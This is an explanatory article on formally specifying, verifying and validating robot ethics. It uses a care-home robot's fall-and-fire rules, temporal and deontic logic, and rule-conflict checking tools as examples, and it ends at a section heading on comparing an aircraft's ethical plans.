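# Formal verification of robot ethics: specifying, verifying and validating what an autonomous system will do

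## Specification, verification and validation of a robot's ethical behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that decides what to do, to some extent without human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and robots that help older people at home, though some leave far more to a human operator than others. Machine ethics is the study of how such machines can make decisions that people would accept as right. Formal verification of robot ethics is the part of this field that borrows most from software engineering. Researchers write down how a robot ought to behave, in logic where they can, and then use mathematics to establish whether its program behaves that way.

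Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), a group of philosophers and engineers, wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* after a week of discussion at a research seminar. They observe that society licenses or certifies things and people that could hurt us, such as chainsaws and surgeons, and ask what could do the same job for a machine that no human directly controls. They answer that someone must specify what the system should do in a particular circumstance, verify that it does so, and validate that these requirements are what the end users want. These terms are much older than robot ethics. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which an engineer doing verification asks "Am I building the product right?" and an engineer doing validation asks "Am I building the right product?"

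### A person on the floor

Suppose a company builds a care home robot with one rule as its specification: whenever the robot finds a person on the floor, it asks whether they want help, and it calls a carer unless they refuse. The managers' first draft might have been "look after anyone who falls". Residents and relatives would have accepted that wording, but engineers could not have verified a robot against it, because it leaves open whether looking after someone means calling a carer, lifting the person or staying in the room.

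Suppose the rule is fine but the program has a fault. If another resident asks for a glass of water while the robot is waiting for an answer, the robot abandons its question and goes to the kitchen. Verification should expose this fault. A month's trial in the home might well not, because the fault appears only when two people need the robot within the same half-minute. The residents could be delighted with the robot at the end of the trial even though it does not follow its own rule.

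The engineers repair the fault and show that the program now follows the rule in every case. Then a resident with dementia falls, breaks a hip and tells the robot to go away, and it does. The program has met its specification, but the family and the doctors would still call the rule a bad one, and they would probably be right. Even if everyone agrees on the rule and the program follows it, the robot can fail in the building because it speaks too softly for a resident who is hard of hearing, or because it misidentifies a man lying behind a sofa as a heap of blankets in its camera image.

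The case is invented, but it closely resembles a published one. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a prototype home-assistance robot whose tasks the developers chose with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One of its sample rules requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent.

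The care robot's last two failures are both failures of validation, but in different senses of the word. Charisi and colleagues use both senses without noting the difference. When they introduce the three steps, validation means confirming that the requirements match what users want, and the rule about the broken hip fails in this sense. A few pages later, it means confirming that the final system behaves as intended once it is active in its target environment, and the quiet voice and the misread blankets are failures of this kind. Both checks are worth doing, and validation is best understood as confirming that the specification and the finished robot in its real setting are what people want.

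Some later papers use "validation" more broadly. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use it to mean checking a set of rules for conflicts and redundancy before any robot is involved. Calinescu and colleagues likewise call requirements "validated" after a similar check. They also call this kind of check well-formedness checking, which is a better name because showing that rules are consistent doesn't show that anyone wants them.

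Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that designers traditionally treated legality and ethics as background qualities of a product, which they addressed at design time and left out of verification. That works while a human makes the decisions. Once the machine makes them, whether it behaves ethically depends on its software's decisions, so someone has to translate ethics into requirements on behaviour that an engineer can check.

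### Checking every execution

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to check a system against a specification written in logic. It requires a precisely stated property and a description of the system that is precise enough to calculate with. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe two main approaches. In deductive verification, or theorem proving, the engineer describes the system in logical formulas and derives the property from them. Software can automate much of the derivation. Luckcuck mentions a proof that a ground rover will not collide with obstacles, in which the prover handled 85% of the steps automatically. In model checking, a tool automatically explores every possible execution of a model or program and tests whether the property holds throughout. Most work on robot ethics uses model checking.

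The properties usually concern time, so researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols to ordinary logic. The box □ means "always", at this and every future moment, and the diamond ◇ means "eventually", now or at some future moment. The language that *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses for a program that drives a vehicle includes both. Languages of this family also have letters for what is going on inside the decision-making program: B for something the program currently believes and A for an action it takes. With these, the part of the care robot's rule about calling for help becomes:

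□ ( B on_floor → ◇ ( A call_carer ∨ B refused ) )

In words, whenever the robot believes a person is on the floor, it eventually either calls a carer or believes that the person has refused help.

The formula closely resembles the rule but has at least two gaps. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that calls a carer three days later satisfies the formula. If the program never deletes old beliefs, a refusal from days earlier also satisfies it. A model checker would pass both robots. Writing the formula makes these gaps easier to notice, which is much of its value, but someone still has to notice them. The four-minute limit in the real robot's rule closes the first gap.

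When a property fails, a model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in the violation. For the care robot with the kitchen fault, the sequence might be that a person is on the floor, the robot asks a question, a second resident requests water, the robot leaves, and no call ever follows. An engineer can replay the sequence to find the fault. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, report a real fault of this sort in the program controlling a satellite. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always return to its path after a broken fuel line had knocked it off. The proof failed because, if a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was still recovering, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once.

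Exhaustive checking can become impractical because each additional yes-or-no fact that a program tracks can double the number of situations to explore. Twenty such facts give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion. Specialists call this state-space explosion. Charisi and colleagues concede that completely verifying a whole complex robot by formal methods is probably unrealistic, both because of practical limits on complexity and because such robots contain components, such as neural networks, that do not work by explicit rules.

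Traditional model checking explores an abstract model of the system, which an engineer often builds by hand and which leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. A successful check shows that the model has the property. Whether the robot has it depends on how well the model matches the code, and an engineer can easily make an error in the model that is not in the program, or the reverse. Program model checking avoids this problem by checking the program itself. As *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains, Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs, runs the code on a modified virtual machine that can explore all its possible behaviours. An extension, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), does the same for the kind of decision-making program that many verified robots use. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), AJPF checks the same code that the robot will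 run, and because it does so beforehand, it does not slow the robot down. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes this kind of checking as typically much slower than checking a model.

### Proof, simulation and testing

Engineers have to test robots in trials, but trials only sample a robot's behaviour, whereas a proof covers all of it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. A single car would have to drive continuously for about 114 years to complete a million hours once, and the public would be sharing the road with an unverified car all that time.

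Simulation is cheaper and safer than physical testing. An engineer can run thousands of simulated falls overnight, including ones that no ethics committee would let anyone stage. Even crude simulators are useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. But thousands of runs still don't cover every possible case, and a simulated floor can behave differently from a real one.

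Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, describe the choice of verification method as a trade-off between coverage and realism. A model checker covers every state of a formal model, but the model leaves out most of the physics. A simulator includes more physics but covers only a sample of the cases. Experiments with the physical robot are the most realistic, but they cover the fewest cases because they take time, equipment and human volunteers. The researchers used all three methods on a robot that hands objects to a human co-worker. When the results disagreed, they traced the disagreements to the formal model, the simulator and the written requirements, corrected those, and repeated the work until the methods agreed. A proof about a mistaken model is still valid mathematics, so the researchers needed to compare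 it with other evidence to find the mistakes.

### The part of the robot that verifiers check

Researchers in this field mostly aim their proofs at the agent, the program that makes a robot's high-level choices, such as whether to call a carer. Fisher and colleagues describe a layered architecture, shared by many autonomous systems, in which the agent sits above continuous control software, and that software sits above the sensors and motors. The control software keeps an aircraft level or steers a wheeled base around a chair. The agent picks a destination, the control layer gets the robot there, and the agent steps in again only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is due. Each layer suits a different kind of evidence: real-world tests for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and formal verification for the agent.

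The agent is usually a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) summarises the model. The program stores beliefs about itself and its surroundings, which may be partial or wrong, and updates them from its sensors, its own reasoning or messages. It has desires, also called goals, and commits to intentions in pursuit of them, sometimes several at once. It also has plans, which list actions that should achieve its goals. For example, if the care robot's goal is to respond to a fall and it believes that the person has not yet answered, its plan might be to move beside them, ask, wait, and record the reply as a new belief. A belief here is an entry in a store of facts, so the term does not require anyone to think that the robot has a mind.

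Such a program suits model checking because its inputs are mostly discrete. It rarely receives the continuously varying distances and speeds that give a control system an enormous or infinite number of possible states. Instead, it receives an alert when a threshold is crossed, and a tool can enumerate the cases with and without the alert. The program's explicit beliefs and plans also help, because an engineer can read them to see why it made a choice. This is much harder with a learned component, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images, and Luckcuck recommends keeping such components away from the robot's executive decisions.

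Because nobody has an exact model of the world, Fisher and colleagues verify the agent's choices given its beliefs, not the results of those choices. They feed the agent every possible combination of perceptions and check that it chooses properly each time. In their satellite example, they could not prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because no program can rule out a broken fuel line, but they could prove that it forms the intention to return once it believes it has left the path. They argue that people judge each other the same way, regarding someone as acting safely if they took the available information into account and competently made the safest choice they could see. The approach also distinguishes a robot that causes harm through a false belief from one that causes harm knowingly, which an accident investigator would want to establish.

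This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it limits what the proof guarantees. In the example of the man behind the sofa, the robot never forms the belief that a person is on the floor, so the condition in the formula is never met. The formula is therefore true, and the proof holds even though the man is still lying there. To show that the robot's choices would keep him safe, an engineer has to add assumptions about the other layers and support them by other means. Fisher and colleagues do this for a robot that searches rubble for earthquake survivors. They first prove, without such assumptions, that the agent leaves an area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If one assumes that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, it follows that the robot either finds the survivor or the area really is empty. That conclusion is only as reliable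 as the sensors, and only tests can establish how reliable they are.

The philosopher James Moor would class the care robot, with its single built-in rule, as an implicitly ethical system. In Dennis and Fisher's summary of his categories, such a system acts well because of how people specified and designed it, without ever considering whether an action is right. It ranks one step above devices that merely have ethical effects, such as fitness trackers. An explicitly ethical system does consider right and wrong when choosing what to do but, unlike a full moral agent, cannot decide its own criteria for them.

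## Turning ethical principles into rules that can be checked

An engineer can verify a robot only against a requirement that has a definite form. Charisi and colleagues describe three forms an ethical requirement might take: a set of explicit rules, a collection of example cases, each with an agreed answer, or a statistical envelope, meaning limits within which the robot's behaviour has to stay over a large and perhaps random set of test cases. They don't think any of these has emerged as clearly the best.

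The form in which an ethical requirement is written determines what engineers can show about the robot's behaviour. For example, a care robot may be required to respect a refusal of help. If this is written as a rule, with definitions of "refusal" and "help", a model checker can search every execution of the robot's program for one that breaks it. If it is written as forty example cases, an engineer can confirm that the robot handles those forty correctly, but can't be certain about any other case. The requirement could also be a statistical limit, such as overriding a refusal in fewer than one in ten thousand simulated falls. Testing can support such a limit if real falls resemble the simulated ones, but the limit still allows the robot to override some refusals.

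Examples have an advantage where people can recognise the right answer but can't define it. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other. Whole numbers record how far each action involves harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, and the system extracts a general principle from these numbers. This principle can be written down as a rule, so a team could start from examples and still have something to verify.

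Most work on formal verification of robot ethics begins with rules, because rules make proof possible. Published guidance rarely provides them. BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, identifies the issues that designers should consider but leaves designers to define the requirements. Other documents set privacy, wellbeing and human dignity as goals, but a program can implement such terms only in a reduced form, with one fixed interpretation that somebody has to choose.

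### From a principle to a rule

The most developed method expresses ethical principles as SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirements of the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". Calinescu and colleagues describe the method in five stages, from listing what the robot can do to verifying its design. Their running example is ALMI, the prototype home robot described earlier, which helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

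The developers begin with the robot's capabilities, because these determine which ethical questions arise. For example, a camera that can spot a fall can also film a visitor. Sometimes a principle calls for another capability. If a robot can tell that someone is unwell, the duty of care implies that it should also be able to alert a carer. ALMI's list contains events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which are values that the robot can look up when needed. HumanOnFloor, SmokeDetectorAlarm and CallEmergencySupport are events. The measure userOccupied records whether the user is doing something that the robot shouldn't interrupt, and humanAssents records whether the user agrees to a call for support. The names of events start with a capital letter, and those of measures with a lowercase one.

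A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then chooses the principles that matter for this robot. The group can draw on laws, professional codes, religious doctrine and local custom. For ALMI, the principles were beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and human autonomy.

No sensor detects autonomy, so the group looks for a measurable stand-in, which Calinescu and colleagues call a proxy. For autonomy they use assent, which the robot can establish through voice recognition. The group decides much of the ethics when it chooses this proxy. A person may say yes because they are confused, or no because they are embarrassed to be on the floor, but humanAssents records only true or false. Every later proof about respecting autonomy will therefore be about recorded assent.

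Finally, the group goes through the capabilities, asks how the robot should use each one in light of the proxies, and writes the answers as rules in a small formal language that reads much like English. A rule looks like this, with optional parts in square brackets:

```
when trigger [and condition] then response [within time]
    unless condition [then alternative response]
```

The trigger is an event, and the conditions are statements about measures. The "unless" part is a defeater, and a rule can have several of them. A defeater with no alternative response simply switches the rule off. Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules for ALMI, which divide into these parts:

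| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater | Alternative response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | none | none |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

In the formal language, R2 is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Under R1, the robot announces a meal within ten minutes, or postpones the reminder if the user is busy. The last part of R3 bans the robot from calling at any time in the four minutes after it finds the person.

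### What "unless" means

Rules with more than one defeater need an order of priority. In a standard example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The SLEEC language groups such a rule from the left, which makes the last defeater the outermost. The outermost defeater whose condition is true determines the response, so if the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains.

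Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work out what such sentences mean in ordinary logic. They start with the word "unless". Most people who are told that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome conclude that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that in Rome she may still join remotely, so the sentence suggests that conclusion but doesn't mean it. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they read "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ". On this reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't specify what the robot does when the user is undressed, so an engineer who reads it as a ban on opening them then will build a different robot from one who doesn't.

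The words "in which case" close the gap. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the full construction becomes:

φ unless ψ in which case χ  =  (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

Applied twice, this turns the curtain rule into three plain conditionals:

- asked ∧ dressed → must open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → must not open ∧ must explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → must open

An off-the-shelf logic solver can combine the translated rules with what the robot currently observes and work out what the robot ought to do. The same translation can therefore guide the robot while it runs and help people examine the rules beforehand. However, Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large rule set.

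In Troquard and colleagues' translation, the second exception counts only when the first one also holds, whereas in the SLEEC language it counts by itself. The curtain rule gives the same result under both readings, but it would not if the last clause were to call a nurse for a distressed user. If the user were distressed and fully dressed, the robot would open the curtains under Troquard and colleagues' translation and call the nurse under the SLEEC language. They mention the other reading as a possible alternative, and both readings are possible in English, so a team that uses both kinds of tool should agree on one before it writes any rules.

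The simple translation also contains no deadlines, so it can't express R2 or R3 in full. It treats "must open" and "must not open" as two unrelated facts. If one rule produces the first and another produces the second, the solver will accept both unless an engineer has added a line making them mutually exclusive.

### A logic of obligation

Deontic logic builds in that exclusion. It adds symbols for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). Permission and prohibition can be defined in terms of obligation: an action is permissible if there is no obligation to avoid it, and forbidden if there is. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines these symbols with "always", "eventually" and "until".

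The meaning of O is defined using possible worlds. At each moment, some worlds count as ideal, meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It is obligatory that the robot calls" is true if the robot calls in every ideal world, and "it is permissible that the robot calls" is true if it calls in at least one. Priya and Rao require that there is always at least one ideal world, so the robot can't have a duty to call and a duty not to call at the same moment. If it did, it would have to do both in that world. This requirement helps with finding contradictions in a rule book, but it makes it harder to describe a real dilemma, where a person seems to have two duties and can't meet them both. Some robots handle dilemmas by ranking ethical concerns instead.

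Deontic logic is attractive mainly because it separates what ought to happen from what does happen. If a robot fails to call after someone falls, the temporal formula "whenever someone falls, the robot eventually calls" is false, but the deontic formula "whenever someone falls, the robot ought eventually to call" can still be true. An engineer can therefore also specify what should happen after a violation, such as alerting the manager.

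Priya and Rao's logic is poorly suited to rules like ALMI's because it counts time in steps and has no operator for "within four minutes". They use it for broader properties of whole systems, such as never basing a decision on gender. They formalised such properties for COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and for a system that predicts loan approvals. An automated theorem prover then showed that both systems satisfied some of the properties and failed others concerning fairness and discrimination. Ghosh and Smith's work is closer to robotics. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, they build a model of an autonomous system from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and run a model checker on it.

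Deontic symbols, which mark actions as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, may add little by the time a computer checks the rules. Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health*, wrote deontic rules for software that looks for signs of mental illness in people's financial data. One rule forbids the system from using anyone's data without valid consent. To check the rules, they translated them into ordinary logical constraints for the Z3 solver, which reported that the rules were consistent.

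However, Z3 demonstrated this with a situation in which the system collected no data, used no data and recorded no withdrawals. Rules that begin with "when" or "if" are all satisfied when nothing happens. Adedeji and colleagues recognised the problem and ran further tests. They described a violation of each rule and confirmed that Z3 rejected it, which it was almost bound to do, since each description contradicted an assumption already given to Z3. A more useful test confirmed that the system could still collect data when it met every requirement. They also concede that deciding whether a patient has the capacity to consent may take clinical judgement, whereas the formula takes the answer as given.

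### A fall and a fire

A better consistency check makes the triggers happen and then tests whether the robot can still obey all its rules. For ALMI, the revealing case is a fall followed by a fire. R2 and R3 each seem sensible alone. Suppose the robot finds someone on the floor who doesn't want it to call anyone, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later.

| Minute | What happens | Consequence |
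|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot finds a person on the floor, who does not assent to a call | R3 forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | R2's deadline arrives | A robot that has called has broken R3, and a robot that hasn't has broken R2 |

Calinescu and colleagues state R3 with a four-minute ban but refer to a three-minute ban when they explain the conflict. The times here follow the rule as stated, though the conflict arises with either figure. With a four-minute ban, the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call by minute 5. The rules are then compatible, but the robot still has to wait a minute in a smoky kitchen before calling, which is undesirable.

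They fix this by cutting the ban to one minute. In the example, the ban now ends as the alarm sounds, and the robot has until minute 3 to call. Even if the alarm sounds at the same time as the fall, the robot has the whole second minute to call.

The shorter ban can still conflict with the fire call if the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot has until minute 2 to call. It may wait, and at minute 1 find someone on the floor who refuses a call. The new ban then runs until minute 2, exactly when the time for the fire call runs out. A robot that phones as soon as it hears an alarm avoids this conflict, but R2 doesn't require it to call that quickly.

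Most people would probably say that a fire overrides a refusal, but this is awkward to write into R3. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a semantics in which the conditions in a defeater take their values at the moment of the trigger. A further defeater, "unless there is smoke", would therefore help only if there was already smoke when the robot found the person, and in the example the smoke comes a minute later. Engineers can instead put the priority in the software that enforces the rules while the robot runs, as ALMI's designers do.

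R3 has another fault, which arises even without a fire. An unconscious person can't assent, so humanAssents is false, just as it is for someone who has refused, and R3 forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never summon help for an unresponsive person. As printed, the rule lifts this ban after four minutes, but nothing requires a call after that, so a robot that leaves the person there indefinitely still complies with R3.

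The repaired rule includes both changes:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater | Alternative response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3' | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | (not humanAssents) and userResponsive | not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute |

If the person is unconscious, userResponsive is false, so the defeater doesn't apply and the robot has to call within four minutes. The repair adds engineering work, because the robot now has to tell whether someone is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect an answer. Applying the rule about autonomy correctly would then depend on how well the network recognises responses, including unclear ones such as a groan.

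R3' also does not help a resident with dementia who breaks a hip and tells the robot to go away. Because the resident is responsive and has refused, the robot must wait a minute before it may call, and even then it does not have to. The family and the doctors should decide whether that is the right rule.

### Finding the faults automatically

A careful reader could find these faults unaided in a set of three rules. But a fuller version of ALMI's rule book has 39 rules, which makes 741 pairs to compare, and some faults involve three rules at once. Calinescu and colleagues describe two ways to automate this well-formedness checking.

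One method checks pairs of rules for conflicts. Software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical language that describes processes by the events they take part in, including an event called "tock" that marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then explores how the two rules behave together. For R2 and R3, it reaches a point where making the call would break R3 and letting time pass would break R2. The same method detects redundancy, where a robot that obeys one rule always obeys the other.

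The other method, by Feng and colleagues, uses a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC to examine the whole rule set at once. The tool works with histories, which are timed sequences of events together with the values of the measures. A rule set allows some histories and excludes the rest, and each kind of fault is defined exactly in terms of which histories the rules allow.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
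| Vacuous conflict | No allowed history contains the rule's trigger | One rule says to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
| Situational conflict | A history breaks no rule up to the moment of a trigger, but every continuation breaks one | A fall without assent, then a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule allows no new histories | A 30-minute limit on opening the curtains, when other rules already ensure 20 |
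| Over-restrictiveness | No allowed history contains some behaviour that people want | Calling within four minutes for an unresponsive person, under the original R3 |
| Insufficiency | Some allowed history contains behaviour that people want to prevent | Under R3', a person refuses help and the robot never calls |

To test for these faults, the tool translates the rules into logical formulas about events and their times, then uses a solver to check whether any history satisfies both the rules and an extra statement. For a vacuous conflict, the extra statement is that the trigger occurs, which rules out the empty answer that Z3 returned to Adedeji and colleagues. For over-restrictiveness, it is that the wanted behaviour occurs, and for insufficiency, that the unwanted behaviour occurs. If such a history exists, the tool displays it. If not, the solver produces a proof that none exists, which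 the tool uses to highlight the responsible words in the rules.

Examining the whole set of rules matters because rules can cause harm together even when no two contradict each other. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that should stay with a person for at least half an hour after a fall. One rule tells it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall, and another tells it to leave within 15 minutes of that call. Either rule alone would let the robot stay for the half-hour, but together they make it leave within 25 minutes of the fall. Comparing the two rules would reveal no contradiction, since a robot can obey both. The tool can detect the problem only if someone also specifies the robot's purpose.

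These last two checks can show whether the rules prevent a stated harm or permit a stated purpose, but people have to think of the harm and the purpose. The check for situational conflicts reports only real conflicts, but it can miss some that arise through a chain of rules after the trigger, so finding no conflicts doesn't prove that there are none.

### Trials with lawyers, ethicists and engineers

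Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies. Besides ALMI, these included a drone that looks for tree disease, a robot that helps people dress, a hospital triage system and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in total, ranging from 15 for the drone to 39 for ALMI. They had reviewed the rules by hand before the tool checked them.

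The tool still found faults in every case study, taking less than a minute for each on an ordinary laptop. The detailed results list 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency that the people who wrote the rules accepted as genuine. These add up to 68, but the paper's summary gives a total of 62. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, which the researchers attributed to the earlier review by hand. The situational conflicts would have been much harder to spot by hand because each depended on particular values of two or three measures out of 20 or more.

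More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, where the rules failed to prevent a possible harm that people had identified. About 60% of the group's repairs were new rules and 23% were refinements of existing ones, so the most common problem was a missing rule. The group also rejected six of the tool's warnings, all about insufficiency, because the stated harm was too general. The group had to debate some cases, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health.

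The results are encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge an obvious weakness, which is that the people who wrote and judged the rules were co-authors of the paper, although they were kept apart from the colleagues who built the tool. The trial shows that the tool finds real faults in realistic rule books, but not how well a lawyer with no stake in the project could use it.

Later trials tested how people use the results. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early version overwhelmed users because it listed the value of every measure at every moment. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all worked faster with it. But these four were the only participants, and each used the two versions on different case studies.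 The new version also autocompleted their typing, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better explanations.

Language models can also help explain a fault. The pairwise method reports a conflict as a string of events ending in a row of tocks, which means little to an ethicist. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, pass that string, the rules and a description of the robot to a language model. The model describes the situation in plain words, names the rules that clash and suggests two repairs. The user chooses one, edits the rules and runs FDR again.

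In a test, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to fix deliberate faults in rules for ALMI and for the forest drone. Without the language model, each group fixed two of four faults before time ran out. With it, each fixed all four, one group in 12 and a half minutes and the other in the full 25. Participants said the explanations made them more confident, though they had some trouble with the rules' syntax.

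The division of labour is sensible because FDR checks the rules again after each edit, so it will catch a suggestion that leaves a conflict in place. But the trial counted a fault as fixed when the conflict was gone. Deleting R3 would resolve its conflict with R2 but leave the robot with no duty to help anyone who falls. "Remove rule" is one of the repairs the language model can propose, so someone who cares about the rule has to read the suggestion before accepting it.

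### Situations that nobody wrote a rule for

A finite list of rules can't anticipate everything that might happen in someone's home. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody could produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They agree, and admit that this makes it hard to say when a rule set is sufficient.

The objection matters because these rules apply only when a trigger occurs. If none does, the robot has obeyed every rule, whatever it does. In an unforeseen situation, the robot therefore follows its ordinary program and may continue fetching the pasta.

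Defeaters help by letting a group keep a simple rule and add exceptions over time, as R3' does for the unconscious person. But somebody has to think of each exception. The original list of capabilities had no measure that distinguished an unconscious person from one who had said no. A checker can search only combinations of the events and measures on the list, so it can't find the gaps that should worry people most, which are in what the list leaves out.

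Another reply is that the rules can be revised. The group can return to an earlier stage of the process from any later one, and engineers can update the software that enforces the rules without retraining the whole robot. Calinescu and colleagues would also like robots to adjust to a particular household's customs after they arrive, but they consider it an open problem to do this without losing what has been proved. Revision often comes after the event, though, and a better rule will not help the unconscious resident if the group learns about the case from an incident report.

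Other forms of requirement have the same difficulty, because a collection of example cases or a set of tests is also finite. A system that learns from examples may respond more flexibly to new situations, but nobody can prove in advance what it will do. Charisi and colleagues also doubt that such a system escapes its designers' moral choices, since someone has to decide which features of each case it uses.

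Turing was also talking about people, who can do almost anything. ALMI can carry ingredients, speak and phone for help, so it has far fewer ways to do wrong, and a few dozen rules may cover most of them. The objection is stronger for a robot that can do more, and it would probably defeat any claim to have a complete rule book for a general-purpose robot.

The last response Calinescu and colleagues offer is to cancel the robot if the group can't agree on the rules, if a rule needs a capability that nobody can build, or if the robot is no longer useful once the group has removed the capabilities that cause trouble. They count this as a good outcome. R3' could lead to it. Suppose no affordable sensor could tell an unconscious person from one who is silently refusing to answer. The group would then have to choose between a robot that overrides refusals and one that leaves unconscious people on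 the floor. If it found both unacceptable, it would have to give up on a robot that responds to falls.

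## Proving that a robot chooses the least unethical plan

A home robot can usually wait while people work out a better rule, but an aircraft running out of fuel can't, and landing at any site within reach may break some rule. People expect a human pilot to follow the Rules of the Air in normal flight but to disregard them if that is the only way to save a life. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out to give an uncrewed aircraft a similar ability in a form that a model checker could examine. They based their test cases on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

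A BDI agent makes the aircraft's decisions. In normal flight it uses plans supplied by a programmer, which the researchers assume have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent compares plans ethically only if none of these applies or the one it has tried isn't working. It then requests new plans from separate planning software and chooses the least unethical.

An earlier and better-known design, Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, forbids actions outright. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as a separate module for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any proposed use of lethal force, checks it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes any use that fails the check. This suits a weapon, which can nearly always hold its fire. But an aircraft that has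 run out of fuel must land somewhere, so a governor that vetoed every harmful landing would leave it with no plan. Dennis and colleagues therefore let their agent violate an ethical concern, but only when no available plan is more ethical.

### Ranking the concerns

The researchers start with four broad concerns: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. They call these concerns formal because they don't refer to any particular situation. The agent also needs to know what would violate them in its current situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore replace the formal concerns with substantive ones for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Substantive concerns name concrete outcomes, such as hitting the runway lights.

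An ethical policy ranks these concerns by how bad it is to violate each one. Each entry has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the flight phase, φ is the outcome to avoid and i is the concern's rank. A higher number means a worse violation, and two concerns can share a rank.

The researchers created a programming language called Ethan by extending Gwendolen, an existing language for BDI agents. An Ethan agent stores its ethical policy and records which plans it has tried for its current goal, so that it doesn't repeat one that has failed. When it runs out of plans, it sends the planner its goal and a list of the relevant concerns. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent compares them. The planner could compare the plans itself if the agent also sent its ranking of the concerns, but the researchers preferred to keep the ranking private.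 For each test case, they wrote a simple stand-in that returned a fixed set of plans, rather than building a general planner.

### Comparing two plans

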